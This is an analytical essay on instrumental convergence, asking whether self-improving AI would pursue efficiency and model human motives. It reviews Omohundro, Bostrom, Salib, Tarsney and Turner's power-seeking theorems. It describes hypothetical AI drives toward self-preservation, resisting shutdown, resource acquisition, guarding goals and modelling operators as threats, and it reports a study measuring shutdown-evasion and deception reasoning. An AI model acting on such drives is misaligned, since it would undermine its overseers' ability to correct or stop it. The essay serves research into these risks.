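# Would a Self-Improving AI Seek Efficiency and an Understanding of Human Motives?

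## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means. A machine that proves theorems and one that runs a warehouse have different goals, but both work better with more computing power, and neither can work once it is switched off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied the idea to AI in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), and *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave it the wording that many later writers start from. The debate since then has mostly concerned the danger that an advanced system would resist shutdown, gather resources or take power from people.

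A milder claim with the same basis is that any machine that learns and improves itself will, by default, become more efficient and come to understand what motivates the people it serves.

The first half of the claim concerns efficiency, which here means how much a system achieves toward its goal per unit of time, computation, energy or material. If a translation program's goal is to produce correct sentences, a version that produces twice as many correct sentences per hour on the same computer is twice as efficient, while producing more incorrect sentences does not make it more efficient.

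The second half of the claim concerns human models, which are any internal representations that a system uses to predict what people want, believe or will do. A human model can be crude, like a table of which customers buy umbrellas when it rains. Having one doesn't imply sympathy, since a swindler models his victims' motives very well. Bostrom makes the general point with his "orthogonality thesis", the view that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, even one as pointless as counting the grains of sand on a beach.

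Evidence that a self-improving AI would seek efficiency is not evidence that it would seek to understand human motives, or vice versa. A chess program can get faster without representing anyone's wishes, and a chatbot can be good at inferring what its user wants while wasting a lot of electricity.

Two words in the claim are stronger than they look, and the first is "any". In a talk in March 2008, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, said he did not care what a system's goal was, or whether its builders had used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, because the same pressures acted on all of them. But even he said "almost every" system, and required it to be sufficiently powerful. If "any" is taken literally, a single counterexample refutes the claim, and one is easy to find for the second half. A program that keeps getting better at factoring large numbers into primes has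 users who type in a number and read off the answer, so understanding their motives would not help it do the job. The claim is therefore only worth testing in a weaker form, about most systems or a wide range of them.

"By default" has at least two readings. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) describes tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so a default is what happens when designers do nothing to prevent it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney starts from an observer who knows nothing about an agent's final goals. A tendency is then a default, roughly, if a rational agent with randomly drawn goals would be more likely than not to show it. The distinction matters because the designers of real systems know a fair amount about what they are building and intervene all the time. A default in Tarsney's sense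 is a reasonable first guess about an unfamiliar system, but it carries much less weight for an observer who has read the system's specification.

### Goals, utility and expected utility

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with a final goal. A *convergent* instrumental goal is one that helps with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. If we treat catching a plane as a driver's final goal, having petrol in the tank is an instrumental goal. It is also convergent among drivers, since it helps them reach nearly any destination.

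Most of the theory describes an agent with two further items: a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how much the agent prefers it, and a set of probabilities, which record what the agent believes. The expected utility of an action is the utility of each outcome weighted by its probability, given that action:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

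A rational agent, in this technical sense, takes the action with the highest expected utility. Omohundro's *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* illustrates decisions under partial information with the choice between two Californian freeways, the 101 and the 280. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the 101 takes 30 minutes when clear and 60 when jammed, with a 30 per cent chance of a jam, while the 280 always takes 42. The average time on the 101 is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 60 = 39 minutes, so a driver who only wants to minimise average driving time takes the 101. If the driver instead has a plane to catch in 45 minutes, with a utility of 1 for catching it and 0 for missing it, the 101 has an expected utility of 0.7 and the 280 has an expected utility of 1, so the driver takes the 280. The choice changes because the driver's utility function is different, even though the driver's beliefs about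 the traffic are the same.

A utility function describes preferences, and it can do so even if nobody has written it down. A training objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down, such as the share of test questions a model answers correctly. This quantity may not be the trained system's goal. The system may have another goal that happened to go along with a good score, or it may have nothing that should be called a goal.

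### Learning and self-improvement

The phrase "learns and improves itself" covers two different kinds of machine. One kind, such as a spam filter, learns within a fixed design. Each time a user marks a message as junk, the filter's numerical settings change slightly, but the program that changes them stays as its engineers wrote it. The other kind, so far as it exists, changes its own design, which could mean its code, the way it trains or the hardware it runs on.

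The early theory was about this second kind. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) describes a self-improving system as one that has formal models of its own program, the programming language and logic it uses, and the hardware it runs on. It writes and runs code, watches its own execution and learns from it, reasons about possible changes to itself, and can change every aspect of itself to perform better. He said that no such system existed yet, but that he knew of at least five groups working on one. Other work uses the term more loosely. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* counts learning as one type of self-improvement, alongside better hardware, and distinguishes between improving, self-improving and recursive self-improving.

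A system that can inspect and rewrite itself could in principle find a wasteful routine and remove it before it causes a problem. A system that only learns within a fixed design changes in response to its training, so if training never penalises waste, there is no obvious reason for the waste to disappear.

Omohundro thought the distinction would fade with time. He expected any sufficiently powerful AI to want to improve itself, because a better version would do everything afterwards more effectively. If he is right, the words "and improves itself" hardly narrow the claim. Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) that self-improvement is less likely than most models of AI development assume. If Salib is right, the claim covers a smaller class of machines, and evidence from ordinary learning systems can't be assumed to apply to them.

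### The two lists

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental values would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He adds that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise these values, so he writes mainly about a hypothetical superintelligence, whose reasoning about means and ends far exceeds any human's.

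He names five categories. Omohundro, five years earlier, had named four drives, and the two lists overlap a good deal.

| Tendency | Omohundro, 2007 | Bostrom, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting more out of the same inputs | Efficiency | Technological perfection |
| Staying in operation | Self-preservation | Self-preservation |
| Keeping the same final goals | Treated under self-preservation | Goal-content integrity |
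| Getting more inputs | Resource acquisition | Resource acquisition |
| Reasoning better | Assumed at the outset, since the systems improve themselves | Cognitive enhancement |
| Finding new ways to reach the goal | Creativity | No separate entry |
| Understanding the people served | No entry; the nearest is game-theoretic modelling, under self-preservation | No entry; the nearest is the value of many kinds of information, under cognitive enhancement |

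Efficiency is on both lists, though Bostrom calls it "technological perfection". At its simplest, this means better ways of turning a given set of inputs into outputs that the agent values. A software agent might want algorithms that let it think faster on the same hardware, and an agent that builds things might want methods that use less material and energy. Bostrom adds that the agent has to weigh the gain against the effort and resources needed to obtain the new technology, learn to use it and fit it in with what is already there. The gain also depends on whose values are used to measure it. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but the handloom weavers whose skills they made worthless may have had good reasons to oppose them. So even the source most favourable to the first half of the claim supports only a weaker version, in which an AI seeks efficiency when it judges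 the gain worthwhile.

The second half of the claim, about understanding human motives, has no such backing. Omohundro mentions game-theoretic modelling, which means working out what other agents will do when their best move depends on one's own. He puts it under self-preservation, next to a scheme for scrambling stored energy so that a conqueror could not use it. The other agents he describes there are rivals and possible attackers. A system might also model the people it works for if they could switch it off, but it would then be modelling them as a threat. *The Basic AI Drives* describes a drive for the system to model its own operation, not human motives. A later list by Omohundro covers self-protection, resource acquisition, replication, goal preservation, efficiency and self-improvement, but not understanding people.

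Bostrom's nearest entry is more promising. He writes that agents will tend to value many kinds of information because better information makes for better decisions, and Tarsney also lists information among the goals that others have proposed as convergent. Facts about people are one kind of information, so if a system's success depends on what a person wants, learning what the person wants should improve its decisions. Economists measure this improvement as the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding with a piece of information rather than without it. But Bostrom doesn't claim that agents will value all information. He notes that knowledge takes time and storage, and that an agent with reliable expert advice at hand may need little knowledge itself. An assistant whose user states exactly what he wants is close to that position.

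Other texts in this literature imply that an AI would sometimes need to understand people. Bostrom allows that an agent might alter its own final goals to make a good impression on possible partners, which it could hardly do well without some idea of how they would react. The Future of Life Institute's *From the MIRI Blog*, a notice of a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that systems indifferent to their operators' goals can have incentives to manipulate, which also requires a model of people. In both cases the system needs the model for a specific tactic, and neither text proposes understanding people as a convergent goal in its own right.

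That absence does not refute the claim, since Bostrom offered "several" values and did not say the list was complete. But it means the case for understanding people has to be built from the value of information in each situation, while the case for efficiency can start from a published argument.

### "Drives" and wants

Omohundro chose the word "drive" by analogy with human drives. A system whose explicit goals contradict a drive can act against it, but at an economic cost, so systems will follow their drives unless they have an incentive not to. This definition doesn't require a system to feel anything, though elsewhere he spoke less carefully of the pressure that systems would "feel".

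Bostrom thought the word "drive" was unhelpful because it suggests a tug on the mind that willpower may or may not resist. His counterexample is filing a tax return. This is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, because it averts trouble that would get in the way of most of their other plans, yet nobody would say that people have a drive to file their taxes. Similarly, an agent may speed up its code only because doing so helps it achieve its other goals, and stop as soon as further speed-ups no longer help.

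The word "want" raises the same difficulty. Salib treats such words as metaphors and says his arguments still hold on that reading, because a system that can carry out complex plans to maximise an objective will act as if it had the mental states in question, whether or not it has them. "Drive" can be read in the same way, as a tendency that is present unless something counteracts it.

### Useful and pursued

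The most important ambiguity is in the instrumental convergence thesis. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out that the thesis contains two claims and an inference from one to the other. The first, which he calls Goal Realization, is that some things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goals, across a wide range of goals and situations. The second, which he calls Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. More plainly, these are the usefulness claim and the pursuit claim.

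His example is money. He has no doubt that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The usefulness claim is about what would serve a single goal, considered on its own. The pursuit claim is about whole agents, which usually have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one of them.

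The gap between what would help a system and what it would pursue appears in both halves of the claim about self-improving machines. Faster code might help a system finish its work, but the system might leave the code alone because its instructions forbid changing it. An assistant could learn a lot about its user from the user's private letters, but have a goal that rules out opening them. The pursuit claim can also fail in a way the bank robbery does not show, because the system may never consider the option. The thesis assumes an agent that looks for means to its ends, and Thorstad remarks in passing that it may not be obvious that artificial agents are well modelled as having and optimising goals at all.

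He then considers a stronger version, in which agents would pursue these values far enough to permanently disempower humanity, and this is the version he mainly disputes. Running faster or correctly guessing what a user wants involves nothing so extreme, but the question of degree still applies. A system that removes an obvious waste of memory when it comes across one supports a much weaker reading of "tends toward efficiency" than a system that keeps looking for savings after its work is done.

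### Where a trait comes from

If a system is efficient or has a good model of its users, it could have acquired that trait in three ways.

- **Specified.** The designers wrote the trait into the objective. A route planner finds short routes because its makers told it to minimise journey time.
- **Trained.** Training produced the trait although nobody asked for it. Thorstad recounts an experiment by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent came to treat collecting keys as a goal alongside opening chests, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.
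- **Chosen.** The system adopted the trait as a means. It worked out, in whatever way it works things out, that the trait would help with something else it was after.

The theory of instrumental convergence is about the last of these. Omohundro (2008) says that his imaginary chess robot would behave in worrying ways because of the nature of goal-driven systems, not because anyone had programmed it to. A route planner that saves minutes because its makers told it to is therefore not evidence for his thesis, however efficient it is. The key collector is harder to classify. Its liking for keys probably began as something useful, but it persisted where keys were no longer useful. If the agent had chosen to collect keys only as a means, it should have stopped at that point. This suggests testing a trait by changing the situation so that the trait is no longer useful and seeing whether it disappears.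 The test is imperfect, because training can also produce habits that switch on and off with the circumstances.

Three questions apply to any system. Would the trait help it reach its goals? Did the trait appear? If it did, was it specified, trained or chosen? Seven cases help answer them. Two are theoretical: the argument about the chess robot and the formal results on agents with unknown goals. Two concern efficiency, and they cover coding agents that rewrite their own software and reasoning models that learn to write longer answers. The other three concern understanding people, and they cover assistants that are unsure what their users want, game-playing systems, and chatbots.

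The third question is usually the hardest, and Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) show why in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*. They tested copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an openly released language model, saved at 16 points in its later training. Each copy answered the same 76 prompts, about topics such as evading shutdown, copying itself and deceiving people, and a second language model judged whether each answer expressed that sort of reasoning. The share that did was 25.0 per cent after the first stage, in which the model learns from example answers, and 38.2 per cent after training on preferences between answers. During reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker rewards correct answers to problems in fields such as mathematics and coding, the share rose to 46.1 per cent about 200 steps in and fell to 11.8 per cent in the finished model.

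Someone who saw only the copy from step 200 might have concluded that training on a goal produces convergent behaviour, while someone who compared only the first stage with the finished model would have concluded the opposite. The size of the swings is uncertain, because a second judge model agreed with the first on 69 per cent of answers on average and on only 55 per cent at the peak. A high score also does not show where the behaviour came from. Alparslan and colleagues say that such an answer shows that the reasoning appeared in the output, but does not establish that the model holds the corresponding goal. The model may have chosen a means to an end, or it may have picked up a way of talking that later training removed. None of the prompts was designed to test efficiency or the understanding of users, so the results are not evidence for or against either half of the claim, but the same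 doubt about origin arises wherever the only evidence is what a system writes.

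## Omohundro's chess robot and the argument for efficiency

It is often hard to tell what goal a real system has, if it has one. Omohundro's best-known thought experiment avoids this difficulty by fixing the goal in advance. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot whose utility function rewards only winning as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot is rational in the technical sense, so it takes whichever action it expects to produce the most wins. Nobody has told it to save electricity or speed up its code.

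Omohundro groups the resources the robot needs to play chess into four kinds: space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can do useful work. Choosing a move uses memory, time and electricity, and a second spent on one position is not available for another.

Suppose the robot finds a way to choose the same moves with half the computation. This frees half of its computing time. Since more wins are always better by its utility function, it uses that time to play more games or to look further ahead in the games it is already playing. Either way it expects to win more, so it adopts the improvement. The argument hardly depends on chess, because a machine that proves theorems or earns money also runs on limited resources and could also do more with the freed computing time.

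The robot uses the same amount of electricity to play more or better chess. A machine can therefore become more efficient in Omohundro's sense while its total consumption stays the same or grows.

Omohundro expected self-improving systems to improve their algorithms, their data compression and the compilers that turn their programs into machine instructions. For example, most computers have a small, fast cache and a larger main memory, with a limited rate of transfer between them. A system could keep its data compressed in main memory and unpack it in the cache, which he thought might improve performance but would be too complicated for human programmers to bother with. A system that could also change its hardware would have reason to build with atomic precision and to use reversible computation, which in principle can run without increasing entropy. These hardware examples are more speculative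 but follow the same reasoning.

In the thought experiment, the robot's pursuit of efficiency clearly comes from its goal, because it adopts faster code purely as a means to winning. But this follows from how Omohundro defines the robot, which pursues whatever is most useful to its single goal. Thorstad's distinction between what would be useful to an agent and what it would pursue therefore makes no difference here. The argument supports a conditional claim about machines that have a goal of this kind, are good at finding ways to achieve it and can change their own code. Formal results on randomly drawn goals test how far the claim extends beyond such examples.

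### Circular preferences

Most AI systems don't have a single explicit utility function like the chess robot's. Omohundro thought that self-improvement would make them more like the robot over time, because a system that examines itself would find and remove its own waste. He called a defect a "vulnerability" if it uses up resources with no benefit by the system's own standards.

His simplest example is a driver with circular preferences, who prefers being in San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. He keeps driving from Palo Alto to San Francisco, on to Berkeley and back to Palo Alto, using petrol on every lap and ending where he began. Each leg takes him somewhere he prefers, so the loop is a waste only if he has another use for the petrol or the time. Nearly any agent with other goals will have one.

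Omohundro also tells of a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival. It attacked the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Natural selection would have removed this weakness if the bird's ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers, but it acts only on situations that occur. Omohundro argues that a self-improving system can also search for and repair weaknesses that nothing has exposed yet. He adds a theorem, adapted from economics, that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must maximise expected utility. If self-improvement removed every vulnerability, machines of any initial design would end up rational in the same sense as the chess robot.

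Bostrom doubts that agents have reason to go that far, though his example is inconsistent beliefs and he does not discuss circular preferences. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 60 per cent chance that it will stay dry. It will pay 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and another 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets takes £1.20 and pays out £1 whatever the weather. But Bostrom points out that an agent that doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, or that has a policy of never betting, loses little by leaving its beliefs alone and saves the effort of making them all consistent.

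This reply carries over to circular preferences only in part. The driver wastes petrol by going in circles even if no bookmaker exploits him. On the other hand, a system might have thousands of circular preferences among options it will never face, and those do it no harm. Omohundro left some room for this in 2008, when he said that a system would have an incentive to eliminate all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive". With that qualification, the two positions are close. A system has reason to repair an inconsistency if the expected loss from it is greater than the resources needed to find and fix it. That supports a tendency to cut out waste the system actually runs into, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will become perfectly rational.

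### The resource balance principle

A system can also waste resources by putting them in the wrong place. Under Omohundro's resource balance principle, a rational system divides a limited resource among its parts so that one more unit would add the same expected utility in any of them. Otherwise, the system could gain by moving some of the resource to a part where it would add more. Omohundro's example is the heart and lungs, which compete for space in the body. If a slightly larger heart would help more than slightly larger lungs, some of the lungs' space should go to the heart.

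An invented example shows how this works in numbers. Suppose the chess robot has 100 units of computing time per game, and spends x units on judging positions and y units on searching ahead. Suppose also that the value of a division is

V = 6√x + 8√y, with x + y = 100

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of time helps less than the one before. An even split gives 6√50 + 8√50, or about 99. The marginal return, which is the gain per unit from a little more time, is 3/√x for judging and 4/√y for searching. At the even split these are about 0.42 and 0.57, so the robot should move time from judging to searching. Both returns equal 0.5 at x = 36 and y = 64, where the total value is 6 × 6 + 8 × 8 = 100.

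That is a gain of only about 1 per cent. With the best division, the robot could match the even split using 98 units, so if working out that division takes more than 2 units every game, it should stay with the even split. A robot that started with 90 units on judging and 10 on searching would have a value of only about 82, and it could spend up to 32 units per game on finding the best division without ending up worse off. The principle therefore gives a strong reason to correct large imbalances but only a weak reason to keep fine-tuning. The robot can spend more units on a calculation that it does once and uses in every later game.

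Omohundro applies the principle to nearly everything in a system's design, including how to divide hardware between memory and processing. He also applies it to what a system remembers. The system should store a lesson about tigers in full if it could save the system's life. It can compress less important memories, merge minor ones into a general model and forget the useless ones. He predicts that rebalancing will be one of the first things a self-improving system does.

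### When an improvement pays for itself

Omohundro stresses that an improvement in efficiency has a one-time cost and brings benefits over the lifetime of the system. Even so, the one-time cost can be larger than all the benefits together. Suppose each game costs the robot 2 units of computing time, and a rewrite that costs 20 units would bring this down to 1.5. If the robot wins the same share of its games either way, it should choose whichever option lets it play more of them. With a total budget of B units, the numbers are

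without the rewrite: B / 2
with the rewrite: (B − 20) / 1.5

When B = 80, the robot plays 40 games with or without the rewrite. The rewrite increases the number of games only if the budget is more than 80 units. With 60 units, it would reduce the number of complete games from 30 to 26, and with 200 units it would raise the number from 100 to 120.

Omohundro's remark that earlier improvements bring greater benefits also follows from these figures. If a robot with 200 units plays 60 games before it thinks of the rewrite, it has 80 units left, and the rewrite would no longer let it play more games. Suppose instead that it made the rewrite at the start and is now considering a second one, which also uses 20 units but only reduces the units needed per game from 1.5 to 1.25. The second rewrite lets it play more games only if more than 120 units remain. If each further rewrite saves less but uses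 just as many units, the robot should eventually stop improving its code and play chess.

The argument for efficiency therefore requires a long horizon, or at least enough work ahead to save more than the rewrite uses, and a goal that more output serves. A robot that wins every game and wants only 30 wins needs 60 units as it is, and would need 65 with the rewrite. Bostrom warns against relying on such limits. An agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could use spare resources afterwards to check and recheck that it had done so. But each check adds less than the one before, and he says the agent would continue only if nothing else it could do had a higher expected utility, so even a small drawback to checking could stop it.

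The argument also requires that resources limit what the system achieves. If the robot can find only ten good opponents a year and already plays each of them as well as it can, faster code will not help it win more games.

Finally, the upgrade has to be reliable and use few resources. If there is an even chance that the rewrite does nothing and games still use 2 units each, the break-even budget rises from 80 to 140 units. A rewrite that can damage the robot is much worse. Suppose it either works as planned or leaves a machine that no longer plays chess. With a 90 per cent chance of success, the robot needs a budget of more than 120 units. With a 75 per cent chance, it expects (B − 20)/2 games, which is fewer than the B/2 it would play without the rewrite, however large the budget B is. A large enough budget can therefore justify an upgrade that uses many units, but not one that is too likely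 to stop the robot playing chess.

Bostrom gives several reasons why even a superintelligence with no rivals might decline to develop a technology. It might foresee no use for the technology, or care too little about the distant future to invest. One of its final values might rule out the method, or it might have bound itself by a commitment. It might also fear for its own stability.

### Salib's objection

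Salib, who first circulated his argument in May 2023, thinks that an AI making a serious attempt at self-improvement could easily end up like the robot whose rewrite leaves it with no interest in chess. He accepts the usual case for fearing highly capable AI, which rests on the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses and on how hard it is to give a system the goal its makers intended. That case doesn't depend on who the maker is, so an AI about to build a more capable AI faces the same danger as people do.

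Salib uses the example of a machine that makes paper clips to work through how an AI might try to protect itself. If the machine builds a stronger system to collect steel, the new system may start dismantling the first machine's hardware. Giving the new system a copy of the first machine's objective may not help, because if the objective counts only the clips each machine makes itself, the two will compete for metal. Salib then supposes that both machines share a single objective stored in one place.

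Even this is not enough, he argues, because a trained system may not have adopted its training objective as its goal. The first machine might have learned to value bending metal into clips, because bending earned it rewards. A more capable successor might discover that casting clips is faster and learn to value casting. The successor would make clips more efficiently but fail badly at bending metal, which is what the first machine values. The first machine also can't simply copy its goal into the successor, because that goal is spread across billions of numbers that nobody yet knows how to interpret.

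Salib thinks that whether an AI would act on this danger depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor, or making sure the successor shares its goals. An AI that can align its successors has nothing to fear from them, and one that can improve itself but doesn't yet recognise the risk will go ahead with improving itself. Salib thinks AIs will most likely recognise the risk first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later solve alignment. He notes that most people can understand the risk, while few can advance the state of the art in AI and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if the decision is up to the AIs.

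### Replies to Salib

Omohundro said in 2008 that if a change subtly altered a system's goals, the system might behave very badly, from its current perspective, for its entire future. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) likewise argues that an AI has an incentive to keep its goals as well as to become more capable. It asks whether the reader would accept a brain implant that raised their IQ but made them want to kill their loved ones.

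But Omohundro expects the danger to make a system careful about changing itself, while Salib expects it to make the system stop. They disagree because they are describing different kinds of system. Omohundro's systems study themselves and write out their goals before they change anything, so they can check that a new version has the same goals. Salib's systems get their goals from training and can't read them. Salib's objection is therefore weak against the chess robot, whose utility function is given, and much stronger against a trained neural network.

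A formal analysis partly supports Salib. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) starts from an earlier result that a perfect maximiser will preserve its goals if it foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current utility function. The paper finds that when an agent is imperfect at choosing the best action, self-modification can make its alignment deteriorate exponentially, whereas incomplete knowledge alone does not cause future misalignment. This confirms that self-modification is dangerous for imperfect agents, but not that they will avoid it, because an agent that is bad at choosing actions may also be bad at refusing harmful modifications.

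Even an agent that understands the risk might decide to take it. If a successor could play a game using 0.5 units instead of 2, it would play four times as many games from the same budget. For a robot with a very large budget, the gamble would be worthwhile as long as the chance that the successor still played chess was more than 25 per cent. Salib's conclusion therefore holds only if the risk of a change in goals is large compared with the gain, or if the AI can wait for a safer method. He predicts such a pause, but an AI that expects people to switch it off next month has little to gain by waiting.

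Competition creates another difficulty, because one AI that doesn't care about its successor's goals could build a successor even if all the others hold back. Salib replies that AIs might cooperate more easily than people do. There may be only a few of them at first, and they might be able to read each other's code or predict each other because they are exact copies. He concedes that people might keep building more capable systems anyway. Machines would then still improve, but not because the existing AIs had chosen improvement as a means to their goals.

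His objection has not displaced the older view. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still lists self-improvement among the instrumental goals, along with control and knowledge of the environment. It counts humans as part of that environment, so it comes closer than Omohundro's list or Bostrom's to saying that a self-improving AI would seek to understand human motives.

### Faster code and new minds

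A system can become more efficient in many ways without building a successor. Readers of the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety research, suggested to Salib that an AI could install faster processors, or make small changes and restore a backup if something went wrong. He was not persuaded that backups would help, because a version whose goals had changed would want to keep its new goals. But he agreed that some improvements carry less risk, and suggested that his argument is about improvements that could plausibly lead to unplanned changes in a system's goals, which a small increase in processor speed is less likely to cause.

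This narrows the objection a good deal where efficiency is concerned.

| Way of getting more done | What could happen to the goals | Force of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing data or compiling the same program better | Nothing, if the program still gives the same outputs | None |
| Moderately faster hardware | Probably nothing | Weak |
| Hardware that runs the system many times faster | Priorities could shift, because the rest of the world would seem very slow | Moderate |
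| Running many copies | Copies whose goals refer to themselves could compete | Moderate to strong |
| Retraining, or training a new system | The new version could learn different goals | Strong |

Salib calls faster hardware a relatively limited and low-risk kind of self-improvement, though he adds that an AI might have to build a semiconductor factory to get it, which people would probably notice. He also thinks safer improvements are less likely to transform what a system can do. If he is right, his objection does little to weaken the case for modest efficiency gains, but it does weaken the case for the dramatic ones Omohundro expected when he wrote of systems completely redesigning themselves.

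The same program can undergo both kinds of change. A chess program can skip lines of play that could not affect its choice, and it will still choose an equally good move after examining far fewer positions. Its programmers can prove this in advance. Retraining the network that judges positions may also make the program stronger, but the programmers cannot prove beforehand that it will. Many practical speed-ups fall between these two cases. For example, engineers often make a neural network run faster by storing its numbers less precisely, which slightly changes some of its outputs. A system considering this change to itself would have to test whether the differences mattered, and the computation used for testing would reduce the net saving.

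## What formal results say about agents with unknown goals

The argument about the chess robot depends on the robot having a goal that more output always serves. To find out how far the argument extends, several researchers have asked what an agent with an unknown goal would probably do, treating the goal as if it were drawn at random from all possible goals. A few of their results hold for every goal, while others show only that an option would suit most goals.

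### Why a free improvement never hurts

Suppose a system has 10 minutes of computing time and two jobs it could do. Job A takes 6 minutes and job B takes 5, so the system can do A, B or neither, but not both. An engineer then offers it a version of its code that does each job in four-fifths of the time. Installing it uses no time or other resources and changes nothing else. With the new code, the two jobs together take 8.8 minutes, so the system can also do both.

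Call the set of outcomes that the system can reach with the old code S, and the set that it can reach with the new code S⁺. Everything in S is also in S⁺. For any utility function U, therefore,

max U over S⁺ ≥ max U over S

because the best outcome in S is still available, and the system would give it up only for something better. A system that wants both jobs done is better off with the new code. A system that cares only about job A does as well as before, and so does one that wants to do nothing, since it can still sit idle. The inequality holds for every U, so an observer can be sure of it without knowing the goal.

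Tarsney proves a more general version. Each option gives his agent access to a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and the agent chooses at random between equally good options. He assumes only that the agent's goal is drawn in a way that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function, and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything. If one option offers all the lotteries of another and more, the agent is more than 50 per cent likely to choose the option that offers more.

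In the example, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the system's favourite. With probability 1/4 the favourite is doing both jobs, and the system strictly prefers the new code. Otherwise it is indifferent and takes the new code half the time. The overall probability that it takes the new code is therefore 1/4 + (3/4 × 1/2) = 5/8, or 62.5 per cent.

Some improvements would help an agent do slightly better at any goal it might have. Tarsney shows that an agent with a random goal is almost certain to choose such an improvement, and would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. He suggests that energy, money and computing power come close to being this useful, though he admits that it is somewhat idealised to say they help with every possible goal. A general speed-up of a system's code has much the same effect as extra computing power, so it probably comes about as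 close. The new code in the example is less general, because a system that cares only about job A gains nothing from it and would run no risk to get it.

The same reasoning applies to information, and therefore to models of humans. A system that learns something about its user for free can still follow any plan it could have followed without learning it. Tarsney connects this with Good's theorem, the result that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. The information can still have zero value, as facts about users do for the program that factors large numbers.

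### Where the derivation fails

Most real improvements have drawbacks. A rewrite uses computing time, and a system with little work ahead may never save as much time as the rewrite took, as with the chess robot. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to enhance its own mind or develop new technology would delay the milk. Gallow adds that choosing among more options takes longer, and that having more options than others do may cause resentment.

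An improvement can also remove options. Engineers can make a program much faster by building it into a fixed circuit, but the circuit can't learn a new task. It therefore can't reach every outcome the program could, so the inequality no longer holds for every goal.

A system may also have a goal that includes restraint. Suppose a user has asked it not to alter its code, and it cares about complying. It then prefers job A done by the original code to job A done by altered code, and it can't get the outcome it prefers once it installs a faster version. A utility function can still describe this system.

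Free information can also harm an agent if someone else's behaviour depends on what the agent will do with it. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent that wants only paperclips will soon have the chance to hand over one clip. A predictor who is never wrong has already given it 100 clips if he foresaw that it would hand the clip over, and nothing otherwise. An agent that learns the prediction has no reason to give up the clip, so it keeps the clip. The predictor will have foreseen this and given it nothing.

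An agent that doesn't learn the prediction may act differently. Suppose it follows evidential decision theory, under which the best act is the one the agent would be most glad to learn it had chosen. It then hands over the clip, because agents that do so are the ones that received 100. Such an agent would give up 90 clips to avoid learning the prediction, and would end up with 9 instead of none. If it could commit in advance to handing over the clip, it would not need to give up the 90 and would end up with 99. The example is contrived, but people do try to predict how a machine will behave, and they may treat it differently depending on what it knows about them.

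### Counting goals

An option that adds some outcomes and removes others is better for some goals and worse for others. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues asked which of these goals are more numerous, for agents that collect rewards as they move from state to state.

Suppose an agent has to go through one of two doors and can't come back. Behind the left door there is a single outcome, such as being shut down. Behind the right door the agent can choose among three outcomes. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four outcomes, and in 18 of them the highest reward is behind the right door. An observer with no reason to think any assignment more likely than another would therefore expect the agent to go right with probability 3/4.

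Turner and colleagues generalise this by swapping rewards between outcomes. If an assignment of rewards makes the left door the better choice, exchanging the reward of the left-hand outcome with that of an outcome on the right makes the right door better. More generally, if the futures behind one door include a relabelled copy of the futures behind the other, then at least as many assignments make the larger side optimal as make the smaller side optimal. Thorstad's restatement of the theorem also requires that the agent have no other way of reaching either set of futures. Turner and colleagues are referring to this comparison of numbers when they write that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

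They also define the power of a state s:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the greatest total reward that the agent can collect starting from s, with each reward multiplied by γ for every step of delay. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which Turner and colleagues subtract because the agent already has it. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1. Power is therefore how well the agent could do from that point on, averaged over many possible goals. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the single outcome behind the left door gives a power of 1/2, and the three outcomes behind the right door give 3/4.

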